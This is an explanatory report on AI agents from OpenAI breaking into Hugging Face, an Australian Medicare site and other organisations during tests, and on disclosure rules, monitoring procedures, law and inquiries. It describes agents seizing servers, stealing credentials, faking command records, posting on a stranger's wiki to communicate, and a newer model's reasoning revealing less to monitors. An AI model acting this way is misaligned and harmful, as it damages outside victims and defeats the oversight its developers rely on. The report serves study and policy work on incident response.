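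The agency also wanted a say in when the breach became public. On 16 September, OpenAI announced that it would publish some incidents within six business days, and the minister's staff worried that this breach might be among them. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A victim needs time to fix a vulnerability before others read about it, but the website had been offline since 15 September, so secrecy was doing little to protect it by the time Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September.

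OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Albanese had called the incident "obviously unacceptable".

### More companies and more victims

Other developers had similar cases. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Meta disclosed a case on 5 August, and in September Google disclosed one involving its Gemini model. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among companies that reported incidents months after they happened.

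These delays don't show how long the victims waited to be told. A company may tell a victim privately weeks before it tells the public, as OpenAI did in Australia, or tell both on the same day. Hugging Face's experience is therefore a poor guide to the typical case, and the Medicare delay may be too.

By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). It was still searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) for more such activity. Business Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that Hugging Face remained the most severe case OpenAI had found.

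The week before Kwon appeared at the inquiry, OpenAI said the search was costing more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 graphics processors. At that rate, 20 days of searching cost as much as all the credits OpenAI had promised to defenders in February.

Some of the activity caused no obvious harm. In early September, outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed this. Filling an abandoned wiki with messages is much less serious than stealing credentials, but the agents were again using a stranger's website to communicate. If OpenAI had treated such episodes as warnings,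 it might have looked for break-ins sooner.

### OpenAI's new incident procedure

On 26 August, OpenAI described how it would respond to future incidents, although it was still writing parts of the procedure. Its planned escalation rules set a required response for each severity level and cover agents that bypass another company's security.

OpenAI also promised to specify which teams must take part and who can isolate a system or approve a restart. Restart approval matters because agents were on the internet again within a day of the 7 July restart. The published plan assigns responsibility to teams but doesn't name the person who makes the final decision.

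OpenAI's new monitoring system is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, it pages someone at any hour, and OpenAI expects responders to rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes or pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a system to stop tests automatically when nobody answers.

This rule could have prevented much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. An alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. If staff had received the alert within 30 minutes and taken the full 30 minutes to decide, they would have begun by 13:03, before the agents read 956 secrets at 14:43 and took control of the machine underneath Artifactory at 15:59. This assumes the alert would have counted as one of the most severe.

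The new rule might have failed had it been in force on 27 June, when responders correctly worked out that agents in a hacking test were scanning the network but saw no need to stop them. Read strictly, the rule would have required a pause because the alert was genuine. But a responder could also call an alert false when it reports real behaviour that looks harmless. OpenAI would make the rule much stronger by stating that explaining the behaviour isn't enough to cancel a pause.

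Later agents may also be harder to monitor than those in the July attack. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour than before. The system that OpenAI says would have caught the July attack depends partly on agents discussing their plans openly. It also examines their actions, and OpenAI is adding other alarms to its network, so less revealing reasoning wouldn't make monitoring useless.

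The plan is much vaguer about notifying outsiders. OpenAI says only that someone will coordinate notices to affected parties "where appropriate". It sets no deadline and doesn't say who counts as affected, how much evidence is enough to warn them, or whom to contact if a security inbox goes unanswered. OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks when it published this plan, and it took another two weeks to send the email.

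A workable rule would require OpenAI to send a first notice within a day of confirming that an agent had entered someone else's system, clearly stating what it didn't yet know. The rule could allow a few more days for cases with no sign of access to private data or live credentials. Some early notices would be wrong, and with more than 100 organisations to contact, that could create a lot of unnecessary work. But checking a log because of a false alarm usually does far less harm than leaving a stolen password active for a month.

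### Public reports are a separate promise

On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced rules for telling the public when models behave in ways their developers didn't intend. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then decide whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases have no fixed timetable.

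OpenAI said the Hugging Face case would have been on the slow track, which is meant for complex cases, especially those involving outsiders, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework therefore has no firm targets for an agent that breaks into another company, although it has them for an agent that hides its own mistakes. OpenAI could still set a date for the first short statement and leave the date of the full report open, since complex cases take longer to investigate. It did roughly this in July, when it made a public announcement within a day and published the technical report five weeks later.

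The framework should still speed up reports of smaller problems. OpenAI released six such reports with the framework, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates between 25 May and 9 August. OpenAI therefore disclosed the oldest problem 114 days after its discovery and the newest after 38 days. IT Pro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc", partly because it often waited to report several incidents together.

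In August, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These measures reduce the chance of another breach while they last, but they don't determine how quickly Anthropic would warn a victim. In October, its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that Anthropic would notify the country's authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". He said Anthropic had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none.

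### What the law required in July

OpenAI's procedures are voluntary, so the company can change them or miss its own targets. Several laws impose binding duties or will soon, but they mostly require companies to report to a government.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | How fast | In force in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Yes, but fines only from 2 August |
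| **EU code of practice** | Developers that signed it, including OpenAI | The same authorities | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Yes |
| **EU Cyber Resilience Act** | Makers of software and connected devices | A national incident-response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | First warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 | No, from 11 September |
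| **California's SB 53** | Developers of frontier models, the most powerful class | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an authority such as the police if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Large developers of frontier models | The state | 72 hours | No, from 1 January 2027 |

None of the rules for AI developers clearly gives Hugging Face a right to be notified by OpenAI. Data-protection laws don't solve this. They generally put the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the personal data, and it can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

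It is also uncertain whether the break-in met the definitions. The AI Act covers incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. Stolen credentials and a few copied datasets may not qualify. The Act also exempts research and testing on models that aren't yet on the market, such as the research model behind most of the attack. But some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, so the exemption may not cover the whole incident.

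The code of practice is a better fit because it specifically mentions serious cybersecurity breaches. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* uses the code to qualify OpenAI's claim that the AI community lacks a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. OpenAI had signed the code, but The Next Web concedes that messages on a dormant wiki don't fit neatly into the code's categories.

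Most of the incidents that must be reported under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act involve death, injury or the results of a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The July agents did fake some records of their commands, and they were in a test of hacking rather than deception. It is much harder to argue that a few small fakes show a higher risk of catastrophe. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed in the US so far wouldn't cover events like the wiki episode, and suggested expanding them.

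The Cyber Resilience Act would apply to JFrog as the maker of Artifactory. It covers flaws that a "malicious actor" has exploited on a system without the owner's permission. OpenAI owned the server and its agents were pursuing a test score, so JFrog could reasonably argue that their exploit didn't qualify. By September, criminals were attacking Artifactory, and those attacks would clearly qualify. The law also requires makers to inform affected users, so it is the only one of the five that clearly gets a warning to people who can act on it.

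### The deadlines applied to real dates

The following dates are hypothetical. They assume that each rule was in force and covered both incidents, and that the time limit ran from when OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

| Hypothetical deadline | Hugging Face, known on 20 July | Medicare, known on 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| **RAISE Act, 72 hours** | 23 July | 15 August |
| **EU code, 5 days** | 25 July | 17 August |
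| **SB 53, 15 days** | 4 August | 27 August |
| **OpenAI's actual notice to the victim** | 20 July | 10 September |

OpenAI would easily have met the deadlines in the Hugging Face case, since it disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July. In the Medicare case, its notice came two weeks after even the longest deadline. A legal deadline would therefore have made the most difference in the Medicare case, where the victim knew nothing of the breach. OpenAI would still have reported to officials in California, New York or Brussels, who would have had to pass the report on to Canberra.

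An earlier starting date doesn't solve this problem. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over its Artifactory server. If that had counted as a serious breach under the EU code, OpenAI would have had to report it by 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. But OpenAI didn't yet know that Hugging Face was a target, so a regulator could at most have asked it to stop the tests. Stopping them might have been enough, but the regulator would have had to read and understand the report and respond within a day.

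The same exercise gives much tighter dates for JFrog. It heard from OpenAI on 6 July, so a first warning would have been due on 7 July and a fuller notice on 9 July. JFrog published its notice on 27 July. The authorities can keep early reports confidential while the maker writes a patch, so reporting a flaw early need not reveal it to attackers. Governments would have learned of the flaw while OpenAI's agents were still exploiting others like it.

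### When nobody intended the break-in

Schneier on Security raised the question of whether computer-misuse law covers an intrusion that nobody intended, and the security researcher Marcus Hutchins said the answer depends on knowledge. The main statutes support that approach. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that a person know the access is unauthorised. A model isn't a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to show intention or knowledge at OpenAI.

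Intent is difficult to prove on the known facts. OpenAI's on-call staff knew on 27 June that agents were moving into other parts of its network, but a company can generally authorise access to its own computers. Nobody has published evidence that staff knew about the attack on Hugging Face before 20 July. Carelessness about where an agent might go isn't the same as intending it to break into a particular company, and even US law's provisions on reckless damage require intentional access.

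A second incident would be harder to excuse if the developer was still running the same kind of agent with the same weak isolation, because a prosecutor can argue that it knew what would happen. Most of OpenAI's known breaches, including the one at Medicare, took place before the company understood the first one, so in those cases a prosecutor would need evidence that earlier warnings had reached the right people.

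The Australian government is considering whether the Medicare breach violated its laws. Australia's Criminal Code similarly requires intention and knowledge for unauthorised access, but it also allows a court to attribute fault to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Prosecutors could then use a pattern of ignored warnings without proving that any one executive knew about the Medicare website. They would still have to show that the culture tolerated unauthorised access in particular, and poor monitoring alone might not be enough.

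Hugging Face would have a better chance with a civil claim for negligence, because it would need to show only that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July, followed by the restart on 7 July, would be strong evidence. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face had given a shared account far too much power and missed its own early alerts, and this argument might reduce the damages. Many US courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and most of Hugging Face's known losses are staff time, rebuilt machines and forensic fees.

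Without a judgment or settlement, victims pay most of these costs themselves, since OpenAI's announced help for Hugging Face and Australia consists of services and support. An agreed payment from developers for clean-up costs would be fairer and would give them a financial reason to isolate their tests properly. It could also discourage them from admitting responsibility, so the scheme would need to charge companies less if they report promptly.

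### The official inquiries

On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the break-in and demanded documents by 1 October. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) quotes his claim that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and continued the tests. MeriTalk points out that METR's review, which Hawley cited, didn't establish when OpenAI became aware.

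OpenAI's technical report partly supports Hawley. Its staff had seen the message board and chose not to stop the run on 27 June. But Hawley's wording could also suggest that OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, which the evidence doesn't support. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* says he asked for records of how the company handles rogue AI activity. The emails and on-call records he requested could show what staff understood at each point.

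Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to immediately give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI answered both senators by pointing to its investigation and published report.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, has a broader inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, which an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the break-in can't have prompted the inquiry, though the commission may well examine it.

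In September, OpenAI urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements for advanced AI, including incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry in October that they would welcome mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering. Their support makes a law more likely, but whether it helps victims will depend on the details. For example, a rule that lets a developer finish its investigation before the deadline starts would have allowed the Medicare delay.

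### A channel between developers and platforms

In its September framework, OpenAI wrote that the industry had no shared standard for disclosing misaligned behaviour. The company planned to develop clearer criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and was working on ways to report incidents to the US government. Those plans mainly concern what to report, but a victim also needs the report to reach someone who can act on it at any hour.

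A basic version would be a list of emergency phone contacts at developers, model-hosting platforms and national cybersecurity agencies. With such a list, the two companies' security staff, rather than the people handling OpenAI's customer query, could have been in touch with each other on 17 July.

The companies could also automate part of the comparison without sending each other live passwords. Hugging Face could run each stolen credential through a hash function, which turns it into a fixed string that can't practically be reversed when the credential is long and random. It would send only those strings to developers, who would search their own logs and storage for credentials that produce the same strings. The search would miss credentials that the agents had encrypted or split into pieces, unless the developer decoded them first.

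At 05:04 UTC on 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face credentials to the message board on OpenAI's server, so OpenAI had data it could have searched for them. Hugging Face was cancelling stolen credentials by 13 July and could have sent out their hashes that week, up to seven days before OpenAI found the connection. One of the recipients of such hashes might be the attacker, who would then learn which thefts the victim had noticed, but that information is almost useless if the victim has already cancelled the credentials.
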